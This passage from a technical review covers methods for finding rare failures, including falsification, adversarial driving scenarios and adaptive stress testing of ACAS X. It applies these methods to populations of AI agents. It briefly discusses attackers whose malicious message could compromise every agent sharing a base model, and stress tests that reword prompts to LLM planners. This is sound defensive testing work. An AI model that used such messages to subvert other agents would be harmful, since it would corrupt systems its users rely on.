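Common causes can be hard to identify even afterwards. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "compute partners" for an outage at its Memphis computing centre, according to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, and no public information has confirmed a common cause. But competitors can share hardware, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported such an arrangement in June. If three services were each down 0.5% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, but a developer who uses one provider as a backup for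 another should not assume that figure.

Shared base models create the same problem, because agents built on one model may misread a message in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee treat the shared model as a common shock whose effect does not shrink as more agents are added, though their numbers are only illustrative. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

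A high correlation between models' errors is not always good evidence that they share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three rival models correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the answers are yes, guesses with a standard deviation of 0.25 that are independent of each other and of the outcome would also have errors that correlate at 0.8.

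### What a likelihood does and does not measure

When disturbances vary continuously, the factors in the product are probability densities, whose values depend on the units. A vertical rate that is uniform between −3,000 and 3,000 feet per minute has a density of 1/6,000. In feet per hour, the same distribution has a density of 1/360,000.

Changing the units of a density can change which failure ranks as more likely. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10^-18 for a near-collision after 36 seconds and 6.5 × 10^-17 for another after 48 seconds. They describe these values as unnormalised measures of likelihood. The second is about twelve times the first, yet they judge that encounter operationally very rare. Suppose each second contributes one density for vertical rate, in feet per minute. Switching to feet per hour would divide the first value by 60^36 and the second by 60^48, making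 the first larger by a factor of about 10^20. The higher density of one three-aircraft failure, 5.8 × 10^-7, does not show that three-aircraft failures are more likely, because it comes from a different set-up with a different starting distribution.

In an agent ecosystem, a trajectory may combine tool outages, which have probabilities, with delays, which have densities. One solution is to replace the exact delay with an event that affects the agents, such as a delay longer than their timeout, and use that event's probability.

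Scoring trajectories by their probability also favours short ones. With 200 purchasing agents and a fault probability of 0.01, a round in which every tool works has a probability of just 0.13. A cascade that takes three tool failures and ends the run in round 10 therefore scores about 10^35 times higher than one that takes three failures and ends it in round 50. The shorter trajectory scores higher because its probability covers every way the remaining 40 rounds could have gone. The tester can correct for this by dividing the probability of each disturbance by that of the most likely disturbance at the same step. A working tool then contributes a factor of 1 and a failed tool a factor of 1/99, so both cascades score about 10^-6. For continuous disturbances, which have probability densities, the same division also cancels the units.

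Even with a sound score, the most likely failure may be unlike the typical one. In an ecosystem of AI agents, for example, a cascade might start if three particular agents lose their tools in the same round, or if any five of 30 other agents do. The three-agent outage has a probability of 10^-6, while any specific set of five has a probability of 10^-10. A search for the most likely failure will return the three-agent outage. But there are 142,506 sets of five, and together they cause cascades about twelve times as often as the three-agent outage does.

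*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the related criticism that AST tends to settle on a single type of failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) instead targets the whole distribution of trajectories that end in failure. Samples from that distribution would include the five-agent cascades in proportion to how often they happen.

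### Checking the ranking under a second model

Every disturbance model is partly a guess, so a tester should check how much the ranking of failures depends on it. A tester who has stored the disturbances that led to each failure can do this by recalculating the likelihoods under another model, without running new simulations.

In the invented example below, each tool is down with probability 0.01 under both models. The first model treats every outage as independent. The second adds a shared provider that fails with probability 0.001, and a tool that is down has a 0.9 chance of staying down in the next round. The probabilities are for the named outages, whether or not any other tools are down.

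| Outages that cause the failure | Independent model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools from different providers, same round | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Three tools from one provider, same round | 10^-6 | about 10^-3 |
| Three tools from different providers, in widely separated rounds | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| One tool, five rounds in a row | 10^-10 | about 7 × 10^-3 |

The last failure moves from the bottom of the first ranking to the top of the second. An engineer who saw only the first ranking would probably start by repairing the two-tool failure, which ranks third under the second model. When the rankings disagree this much, it is worth collecting data to decide between them, in this case on how long outages last and how often tools fail together.

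Recalculating can only reorder the failures the search has already found. A search guided by the independent model might have missed a failure with a probability of 10^-10, so the tester should also repeat the search under the second model.

### Budgets for hostile disturbances

None of these probabilities is suitable for modelling an attacker. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers look for weaknesses and return to those that work. Nagaraj and Lee observe that in a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses quantities that chance would otherwise set. The fault profile of Iannillo and colleagues therefore excludes attackers, and *MA-Mesh* tests attacks separately from random faults.

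A tester can avoid estimating how likely an attack is by giving the attacker a budget, such as control of two agents and ten false messages, and searching for the worst outcome within it. Raising the budget step by step shows how much an attacker needs to cause a failure. For example, the search might find a cascade with two hostile agents but none with one.

The budget should reflect the resources an attack requires. If 200 agents share a base model, a malicious message that works on one may work on all of them, so capturing the whole population may take few more resources than capturing one agent. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents but the resources required stay fixed, the risk to the system grows with the population.

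Random faults can keep their probabilities in such a search, but the tester has to consider what the attacker can observe. Suppose an attack works only while a price tool is down, and the tool is down in 1% of rounds. An attacker who strikes in a random round succeeds 1% of the time. If outages are independent from round to round, an attacker who can see outages and wait for one will get an opportunity in about 40% of 50-round runs.

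## Looking for any failure: falsification tools and adversarial driving scenarios

Falsification looks for disturbances that push a run's failure score, such as its temporal-logic robustness, below zero. It ignores how likely those disturbances are, so the tester decides only which ones to allow.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. An input consists of ten numbers: seven throttle settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and three brake settings. The simulator interpolates between them. Using two of their inputs, one round of the search goes like this:

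1. Propose an input: full throttle for the first three settings, then none, with no braking.
2. Simulate it. The car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds.
3. Score it. The result is about 0.4, a near miss.
4. Update the proposal. The fourth throttle setting applies at 25 seconds, after the deadline, but the throttle starts falling towards it at about 17 seconds. Full throttle throughout takes the car to 120.2, so the score is −0.2 and the search is over.

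### Choosing the next input

Falsification algorithms differ mainly in the fourth step. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current input. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and it keeps one that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). If β is 1, it keeps a change that raises the score by 2 about 14% of the time. Accepting some of these changes lets the search leave a local minimum, where every small change raises the score even if a failure exists elsewhere. Nelder-Mead keeps n + 1 candidates for an input of n numbers and repeatedly moves the worst one towards or past the others. It has no similar mechanism for leaving a local minimum. Evolutionary search keeps a larger population, combines the candidates with the lowest scores and mutates the results.

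All three treat a run as one long input, which makes long runs hard to search. Other methods also use the states a run passes through. A rapidly-exploring random tree picks a random target state, finds the nearest state that any earlier run has reached, and tries to steer from there towards the target, so it can reuse the first part of an old run. But the nearest state can be a bad place to start if nearness is measured by distance alone. A car 10 metres from the target and driving away from it may need longer to get there than a car 50 metres away and approaching.

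Monte Carlo tree search also branches from earlier runs, but it runs more simulations from the branches with the best results so far. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses each disturbance based on the current state. The table draws on the comparison by Corso and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | A score for each completed run | Long runs, which have too many possible inputs |
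| Nelder-Mead | The same, with numerical inputs | Many local minima, unless it restarts often |
| Evolutionary search | A score and a way to combine inputs | No guarantee that it will converge |
| Rapidly-exploring random tree | Access to states, a distance between them, and exact replay or restart | Random outcomes; long runs, which need huge trees |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Control over the disturbance at each step | Continuous disturbances, unless the tester samples or discretises them |
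| Reinforcement learning | A simulator that can reset and step forward | Small budgets; training is often unstable |

### How current tools compare

Two open-source MATLAB toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, became the standard tools for this work. The user supplies a simulator and a temporal-logic rule, and the toolbox turns the rule into a score and minimises it. Both offer simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Breach adds Nelder-Mead with restarts and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which directions of change are most promising. S-TaLiRo also includes plain random sampling, a useful baseline.

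Several newer tools build on these two, and an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, compares them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which includes eight tools. The benchmarks include the automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a pacemaker and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Each tool gets ten trials per rule, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial.

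The table gives results for four rules about the transmission. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and ForeSee combines tree search with CMA-ES. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a fast-to-evaluate statistical model to the scores.

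| Rule to break | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, stay there 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed below 65 for the first 20 | 10 (327) | 10 (35) | 10 (149) | 8 (239) | 9 (472) |

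GPT-5 broke the first two rules on its first attempt every time, presumably because the names "throttle" and "speed" suggest flooring the accelerator. The benchmark is also public and more than a decade old, so it may have been in the model's training data. GPT-5 needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling on the gear rule, where the names help less. The similar tool built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 rules.

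With inputs in the competition's fixed format, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 29 rules, and the hardest of those 15 took only 472 runs on average. About half the benchmark therefore concerns failures that are not rare, unlike the purchasing cascade, which takes 100,000 runs on average to find. No tool found a violation of the rule for a steam condenser. The condenser may be unable to violate it, or the tools may have missed the failure.

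The format of the inputs can matter more than the algorithm. One rule requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation of this rule in one of ten trials when entrants could choose their own input format, and in all ten when the inputs had to be a series of constant steps.

Khandait and colleagues name no winner, and the averages are only roughly comparable. The averages leave out failed trials, and one team wrote extra scoring functions by reverse-engineering each model, while CRLFal was run with a self-imposed limit of 100 simulations per trial. The organisers check the submitted inputs where their software allows, but could not confirm every reported failure.

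### Making other drivers cause a crash

In tests of automated driving, the search usually controls the other road users. A common method starts from recorded traffic, selects a car near the test car and changes its path to cause a collision. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) instead inserts a new car into the recording. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) lets the tester choose the type of collision and the time until it happens.

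A search that only minimises distance produces cars that drive strangely. *RCG* (2025) makes this criticism of two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL, and bases its own attacking cars on real crashes. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the attacking car in two ways. A neural network trained on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo predicts which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate a car would normally use next. Twice a second, SaFeR considers the 20 most likely moves and picks the one that brings the attacking car closest to the test car. It also avoids moves after which a second network predicts that even ideal driving could not prevent a crash.

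SaFeR was tested on 1,000 Waymo scenes in two stages. In the first stage, the test car followed its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate is the share of scenes in which the attacker hit it. In the second, a planner that reacts to traffic drove the test car, and the solution rate measures how often it avoided a crash. The speed divergence compares the attacker's speeds with those in the recordings, and lower values are more realistic.

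| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| SaFeR without the avoidability constraint | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| SaFeR with the 10 most likely moves | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| SaFeR with the 50 most likely moves | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |

The avoidability constraint lowers the collision rate by about seven percentage points and raises the solution rate by 34. Allowing 50 moves instead of 20 raises the collision rate by only three points but triples the speed divergence. Even when each move is limited, the whole manoeuvre can still be unlikely. If an attacker makes 16 moves in eight seconds, each ten times less likely than the most likely move, the sequence is 10^16 times less likely than the most likely sequence.

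The car in the collision-rate test never reacts to the attacker, so the collision rate does not show that any driving system is at fault. Adv-BMT's low solution rate shows only that one planner failed to avoid most of its collisions, though Cui and colleagues take it as evidence that most are unavoidable. A better planner might have avoided them, and collisions that can be avoided would be the most useful scenarios. The same planner drove the test car in part of the data used to train SaFeR's second network, so SaFeR may have had an advantage.

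*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) tested a working driving controller directly in the CARLA simulator. One language model positioned two cars around the test car and set their speeds, and a stronger model gave it advice when progress stalled. Across two speed settings, 90.8% of these scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for a genetic algorithm and 64.0% for an earlier language-model method. The advice did not raise the collision rate. At the higher speed setting, scenarios written with advice made up 78% of all scenarios and 77% of the collisions.

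To judge whether a collision was avoidable, they examined the two seconds before it. They counted it as avoidable if the test car at any point had five metres of free space to the side, or enough clear road ahead to stop. For a car at speed v, in metres per second, braking at 6.5 m/s², the required distance in metres is:

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

This comes to about 57 metres at 60 miles per hour and 37 metres at 48. By this measure, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable when the test car's target speed was 60, and 80.3% when it was 48. With a different, learned controller at the higher speed setting, the figure was 84.1%. The proportion therefore depends heavily on how the test car drives, as well as on the generator.

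The measure is crude, as Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge. If another car hits the test car from the side and the road ahead is clear, the collision counts as avoidable, even though braking might not have prevented it. The researchers also did not measure how realistically the other cars behaved. The study provides some evidence that the search exposed avoidable faults, but it does not give a reliable count of them.

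### When a crash is worth fixing

An engineer can reasonably dismiss a crash that nobody could have avoided, or one that depends on behaviour no real driver would show. Realism constraints address the second objection, provided they do not also exclude the rare behaviour that causes real accidents. In some of SaFeR's scenarios, the attacker refuses to give way at an intersection, as real drivers sometimes do.

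Another approach is to use rules about blame. Corso and colleagues describe searches that penalise other cars for breaking traffic laws. Some testers also count it as a failure when the test car breaks rules designed to prevent at-fault collisions. Penalising other cars steers the search away from many pointless crashes, but it can also exclude useful ones. For example, a driver who refuses to give way is to blame for a collision, but a good automated car should still brake if it has time.

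The most direct way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to run the same scenario with another driving policy. If that policy avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable. If it crashes too, a different policy might still avoid it, so testers should try several. They also need to check that the successful policy is not too cautious to be useful, for example because it keeps the car parked.

### From steering inputs to agents' messages

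Falsification needs only a simulator and a score, so a tester could apply it to a population of AI agents. But the competition's closest equivalent to an ecosystem is a line of five cars, and the search controls only the first car's throttle and brake. The competition's results therefore do not show how well these algorithms would handle hundreds of agents, though the way they work suggests where they would struggle.

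In the example with 200 purchasing agents, an input consists of 10,000 yes-or-no choices about whether each agent's tool fails in each round. Nelder-Mead would need 10,001 runs to score its starting candidates, and it cannot move halfway between a working tool and a failed one. Simulated annealing can change one choice at a time, and evolutionary search can combine the early failures from one run with the late failures from another. Both methods still need a score that changes before the cascade begins.

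Text is harder to search because the size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Adding "not" to a message can reverse its meaning, while replacing ten other words may change nothing. The tester can limit the search to a fixed list of messages, but it will then find only failures those messages can cause. A language model can propose new messages, but the tester must check that they stay within the permitted disturbances.

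Rapidly-exploring random trees are also harder to use with AI agents, because they need a measure of distance between states and agents' states have no natural one. Two agents' memories may differ only in one false price, but that price may decide whether a cascade starts. The tester could compare states by how many agents hold a false record, but the same number can be harmless or dangerous depending on which agents are affected. Recorded conversations are also a weaker starting point than recorded traffic. Once the search changes one message, the recorded replies may no longer make sense, so the agents that receive it have to run live.

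Random outcomes can also mislead the search. Suppose every pattern of tool failures leads to a cascade 1% of the time because of the agents' random choices. A search that tries 1,000 patterns once each will report about ten failures, although none of those patterns is worse than the rest. Running each reported pattern another 100 times would reveal this, since an ordinary pattern would cause about one cascade, while a pattern that makes cascades likely might cause 60. Replaying the agents' recorded outputs would reproduce the original cascade but would not show whether the pattern made it likely.

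Testing whether a failure was avoidable also requires repeated runs. The tester can change how the agents behave, for instance by making them check a price before copying it, and compare how often the same tool failures lead to a cascade with and without the change. Blame is harder to assign than in traffic, because a false record can spread through 100 agents that each had good reason to trust the one before.

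## Looking for the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

Falsification ignores probability, so it treats a failure that needs one late message the same as one that needs fifty. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses the disturbance model to distinguish them. It looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves this problem:

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

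As Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, no other failure can be more likely than the solution. This limits the likelihood of each individual failure trajectory, but not the total probability of failure.

### Turning the objective into a reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turned the objective into one:

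- At each step before the end of the run, the reward is log p(x_t | s_t).
- If the run ends in failure, the final reward is R_E, a constant of zero or more.
- If the run ends without failure, the final reward is −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total reward. A disturbance with probability 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.7, and one with probability 10^-6 reduces it by 13.8.

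Whether a failure scores higher than a near miss depends on how these quantities are scaled. Suppose R_E is 0, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* describes as the usual choice. One run ends in failure. Another misses failure by 30 units, but its log-likelihood is 40 units higher, which makes it about 2 × 10^17 times more likely. The near miss loses 30 for missing and gains 40 for being more likely, so its score is 10 higher than the failure's. The search would then return the near miss, even though it had found a failure.

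Even the unit of distance matters. In the aircraft study, d is the straight-line distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are at least 100 feet apart, so if d is in feet, the penalty for a miss is at least 100. A failure then scores below a near miss only if it is more than 10^43 times less likely. In metres, the minimum penalty is about 30, and the factor drops to about 10^13.

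The simplest remedy is to widen the gap in reward between runs that end in failure and runs that don't. Koren and colleagues subtract a large constant (10,000 in an example with a pole balanced on a cart) from the reward of every run that ends without failure. Raising R_E has the same effect. For the 200 purchasing agents, each additional tool failure lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6. With R_E at 100, a cascade could need 21 more tool failures than a near miss and still score higher.

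Rescaling does not correct a poor measure of distance. Two aircraft that pass 510 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically are only 10 feet from a near mid-air collision, but their straight-line distance is 518 feet. Two that pass with one 110 feet directly above the other are also 10 feet from a near mid-air collision, but their straight-line distance is only 110 feet. The search would score the second pair much higher, even though both pairs are equally close to a near mid-air collision.

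### Tree search when the simulator hides its state

Monte Carlo tree search has to return to points in earlier runs, which is difficult when the tester can neither read nor restore the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the search choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a program's random number generator. If all the randomness in the simulator comes from that generator, the same seeds always produce the same run. The search can therefore identify a state by the list of seeds that led to it, and return to that state by replaying the list from the start.

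One iteration of the search goes like this:

1. Reset the simulator to its initial state, which is the root of the tree.
2. Let N be the number of earlier visits to the current point in the tree. If the search has tried fewer than kN^α seeds there, draw a new one at random.
3. Otherwise, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Here Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, and n is how often the search has tried it.
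4. Advance the simulator one step with the chosen seed. Repeat from step 2 until the run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, and add that point.
5. Finish the run with random seeds. This part is called a rollout.
6. Update Q for the seeds chosen within the tree. If the run has the highest total reward so far, save its complete list of seeds.

The limit in step 2 is called progressive widening. Without it, the search could try a new seed on every visit and never learn which are good, because there are so many possible seeds. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000.

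The formula in step 3 balances seeds that have earned high rewards against seeds that the search has hardly tried. With c at 100 and N at 2,000, a seed tried six times gets a bonus of 113, and one tried 100 times gets 28. The search will choose the seed tried six times unless its average reward is more than 85 units lower. c has to suit the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for missing is 10,000, a bonus of 113 will make little difference.

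If the search spread 2,000 visits evenly over 320 first seeds, each would get only about six. The rollout would then generate much of a 50-second encounter. The best run may therefore depend heavily on seeds that the tree does not record, so step 6 saves the whole list.

However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a manoeuvre by adjusting it slightly. Each seed also sets every disturbance in its step, so the search cannot keep one pilot's good move while changing the other's.

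With AI agents, replay works only if the seeds control all the randomness. A language model that runs on another company's servers may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the same seeds could lead to a different state. A tester could prevent this by storing each reply and reusing it whenever the same prompt comes up.

### Near-collisions between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from the radar-based encounter model and ran a separate search on the ACAS X prototype from each. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps, and 18 of the 100 found a near mid-air collision. For each of the other 82, the results do not show whether the search missed one or none was possible from that starting point.

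In a separate experiment, they gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation the same computing time on a laptop. Comparing time rather than the number of runs is fairer to Monte Carlo, because tree search does extra work between runs. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo found none at any of the time limits.

The researchers sorted the near-collisions by hand and found four main patterns:

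- The aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its first advice but before the pilot responded, as in the encounter described at the beginning.
- One aircraft turned or changed altitude unusually fast. In one case, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended rapidly, and the two were almost head-on when they met.
- A pilot manoeuvred against the advice during the response delay and only then complied. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and the manoeuvre usually had to be very aggressive to cause a near-collision.
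- An aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or descended towards another as they were about to pass.

Few near-collisions had a single cause. In the first example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had made two vertical manoeuvres before receiving any advice. Fixing one cause can also create other problems. By intervening earlier, ACAS X could prevent some collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but it would also issue more unnecessary alerts. The researchers concluded that the designers have to weigh this benefit against the extra alerts.

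They reported their findings to the ACAS X development team, which used stress tests alongside much larger random simulations. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case. The searches mainly helped the team understand the remaining risk. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that stress testing provides no guarantee because it does not cover every scenario, so the searches could not show that the remaining risk was acceptably small.

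### Failures in one system but not the other

When engineers replace a system, they also want to know whether the new one fails where the old one did not. Differential AST searches for such cases by running two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. Both receive the same seeds, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the same seed may produce different manoeuvres, because the disturbance model depends on the state.

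The search receives R_E if the system under test fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. If neither fails, the reward is the baseline's miss distance minus that of the system under test. If only the system under test fails, the reward is R_E plus the baseline's miss distance. The total also includes the log-likelihoods from both simulators.

This reward also needs careful scaling. Suppose R_E is 0 and the likelihoods are equal. A run in which the aircraft miss each other by 500 feet with ACAS X and by 2,000 feet with TCAS scores 1,500. A run in which ACAS X fails and the aircraft miss each other by 300 feet with TCAS scores only 300, although the tester is looking for this kind of run. R_E would have to exceed 1,200 for the second run to score higher.

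Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations in each direction, with 3,000 iterations per search, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations they came from | 10 | 22 |

The individual cases revealed specific weaknesses in ACAS X. It tends to issue advice later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, both aircraft were moving vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advice to level off, but the aircraft crossed before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its original advice, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely.

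Several of the TCAS failures involved reversals. In one, TCAS told the aircraft to cross altitudes, then reversed the advice just before they did. In another, repeated advice and delayed responses made the aircraft cross three times. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X may have avoided this second near-collision partly because it better estimates another aircraft's vertical speed from altitude readings in 25-foot steps.

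Their search produced 39 near-collisions with TCAS and 28 with ACAS X, which they found reassuring because large random simulations also show that ACAS X is safer. But these counts are weak evidence by themselves. Even if all 67 near-collisions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. They are not independent, because several paths often came from one starting situation and may be minor variations of each other. The starting situations are better to compare, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20.

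A larger sample would not fully solve the problem, because the counts show how many failures the search could find, not how often they would happen. A system with ten likely failures can be more dangerous than one with a hundred extremely unlikely ones. Among the differential examples that Lee and colleagues describe, an ACAS X near-collision has the highest probability density, at 2.7 × 10^-4. Densities are also an imperfect guide, but they do take likelihood into account.

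### Neural networks in place of tree search

A neural network that outputs disturbances directly can fine-tune them, which tree search over seeds cannot do. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches in a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk. The search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The car ignores pedestrians until they are in the road.

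In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision. The number of simulator steps for tree search is the average for one run. The researchers published this average multiplied by 100 to represent the work needed for a reliable result.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Tree search: reward | Neural network: steps | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the car's lane | 4.9 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
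| One pedestrian, starting farther back | 18,500 | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found a more likely collision in every scenario, but its speed advantage is less clear. The researchers report that it needed less than 1% as many steps, but that figure depends on the multiplication by 100. Compared with a single run, the network took about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and 43 times as many in the second.

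Much of the difference in reward came from sensor errors. The most likely error is zero, but tree search could not keep the errors at zero because each seed changes everything at once. Without the sensor errors, tree search's reward in the first scenario would have been −71, close to the network's −62.

The reward in this study is only a stand-in for likelihood. At each step it is −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. Under the normal distribution the researchers assumed, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2 instead, so the two measures can rank trajectories in opposite ways. One disturbance of ten standard deviations has a penalty of 2.4 in the reward but reduces the log-likelihood by 50. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 6.9 but reduce the log-likelihood by only 5. The reward can therefore favour a single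 violent movement over several mild and far more likely ones.

In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Only the second scenario revealed a flaw to fix in the car, which did not watch for people about to step off the kerb. Koren and colleagues recommend counting as failures only collisions for which the car is responsible, although this requires a formal definition of responsibility.

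### When rewards come late or not at all

Some systems cannot run one step at a time. The flight-path predictor in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* needs the whole flight plan before it calculates anything. The search therefore chooses 12 waypoints and the winds at each, runs the predictor once at the end, and passes the reward back through the tree. The researchers rescaled the miss distance to a range similar to that of the likelihood, so that the likelihood would not overwhelm it.

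They also changed the reward for failures to account for severity. A run without a failure receives log p − d, and a run with a failure receives 100 times that amount. The distance d is negative for a failure, and more negative for a worse one. The multiplication rewards severe failures but can penalise mild ones. If log p is −50 and d is −20, the failure scores −3,000, while a run with the same likelihood that misses failure by a distance of 10 scores −60. The researchers caution that this reward may not suit other problems.

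In 5,000 runs, their search produced 4,394 failures, compared with five for plain Monte Carlo and none for routes sampled from a navigation database. But the search kept finding the same failures or slight variations of them. Many failures came from routes with two consecutive waypoints in the same place, which the disturbance model allows but makes unlikely. The 4,394 failures may therefore reflect only a few faults in the software.

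Go-Explore can find failures without a miss distance. Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to simulators with hidden states by storing the actions that led to each promising point and repeating them to get back there. They compared it with tree search and a neural network, giving each method 100 rounds of 500 runs. When the reward left out the distance between car and pedestrian and each run had 50 steps, tree search and Go-Explore found collisions but the neural network did not. The collisions tree search found were more likely than Go-Explore's. With 100 shorter steps per run, only Go-Explore found collisions. But when the reward included the distance, Go-Explore did worst and the neural network did best. Go-Explore is therefore most useful when the tester has no good failure score and the runs have many steps.

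### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extended AST to a larger system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, testing collision avoidance on a ship that meets several hostile ships at once. The simulator combines separately compiled models of parts such as the hull, engine and rudder, and hides much of their internal state. The search uses a neural network with memory, which can infer some of that hidden state from what has already happened.

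Earlier maritime searches changed a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, which often produced jerky and unrealistic courses. Sitorus and colleagues instead let each hostile ship choose a new waypoint only when it reaches the previous one, and every waypoint must take it closer to its destination. An earlier version with a single hostile ship had found only near-collisions. The new search also learns from many traffic situations and can be used in others, whereas tree search starts again from every initial situation. The researchers could also make the new search work against a different version of the collision avoidance system.

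*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied AST to a commercial driving planner that had no failures in random simulation. A stronger reward for getting close to other vehicles produced more failures and more severe ones. Lowering another setting made the disturbances more likely but produced fewer failures. DiFS, a method that samples failures with a diffusion model, consistently found the most likely failures. The researchers could test only a limited range of AST settings, so a better-tuned search might have come closer to DiFS's results.

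Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) also apply AST to language models in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. They study how language-model planners respond to altered observations, including prompts reworded without changing their content. A planner is closer to an agent ecosystem than a car or a ship is, but it is still only one component of such a system. A reworded prompt also has no obvious probability, so a search over wordings can find failures, but the tester can't tell which is most likely without estimating how often each wording occurs in practice.

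### Where the search falls short

AST can settle on a failure that is far from the most likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer designed one scenario in which average behaviour leads to a collision, so the best possible reward is known to be zero. Tree search and Go-Explore barely improved after finding their first collision, and even the neural network, which did best, fell short of zero. Further training that worked backwards from the collisions brought tree search and the neural network close to zero. In most problems, the tester does not know the best possible reward and so cannot compare results against it. Repeating the search from different random seeds helps, because widely different answers mean that at least some searches stopped too early.

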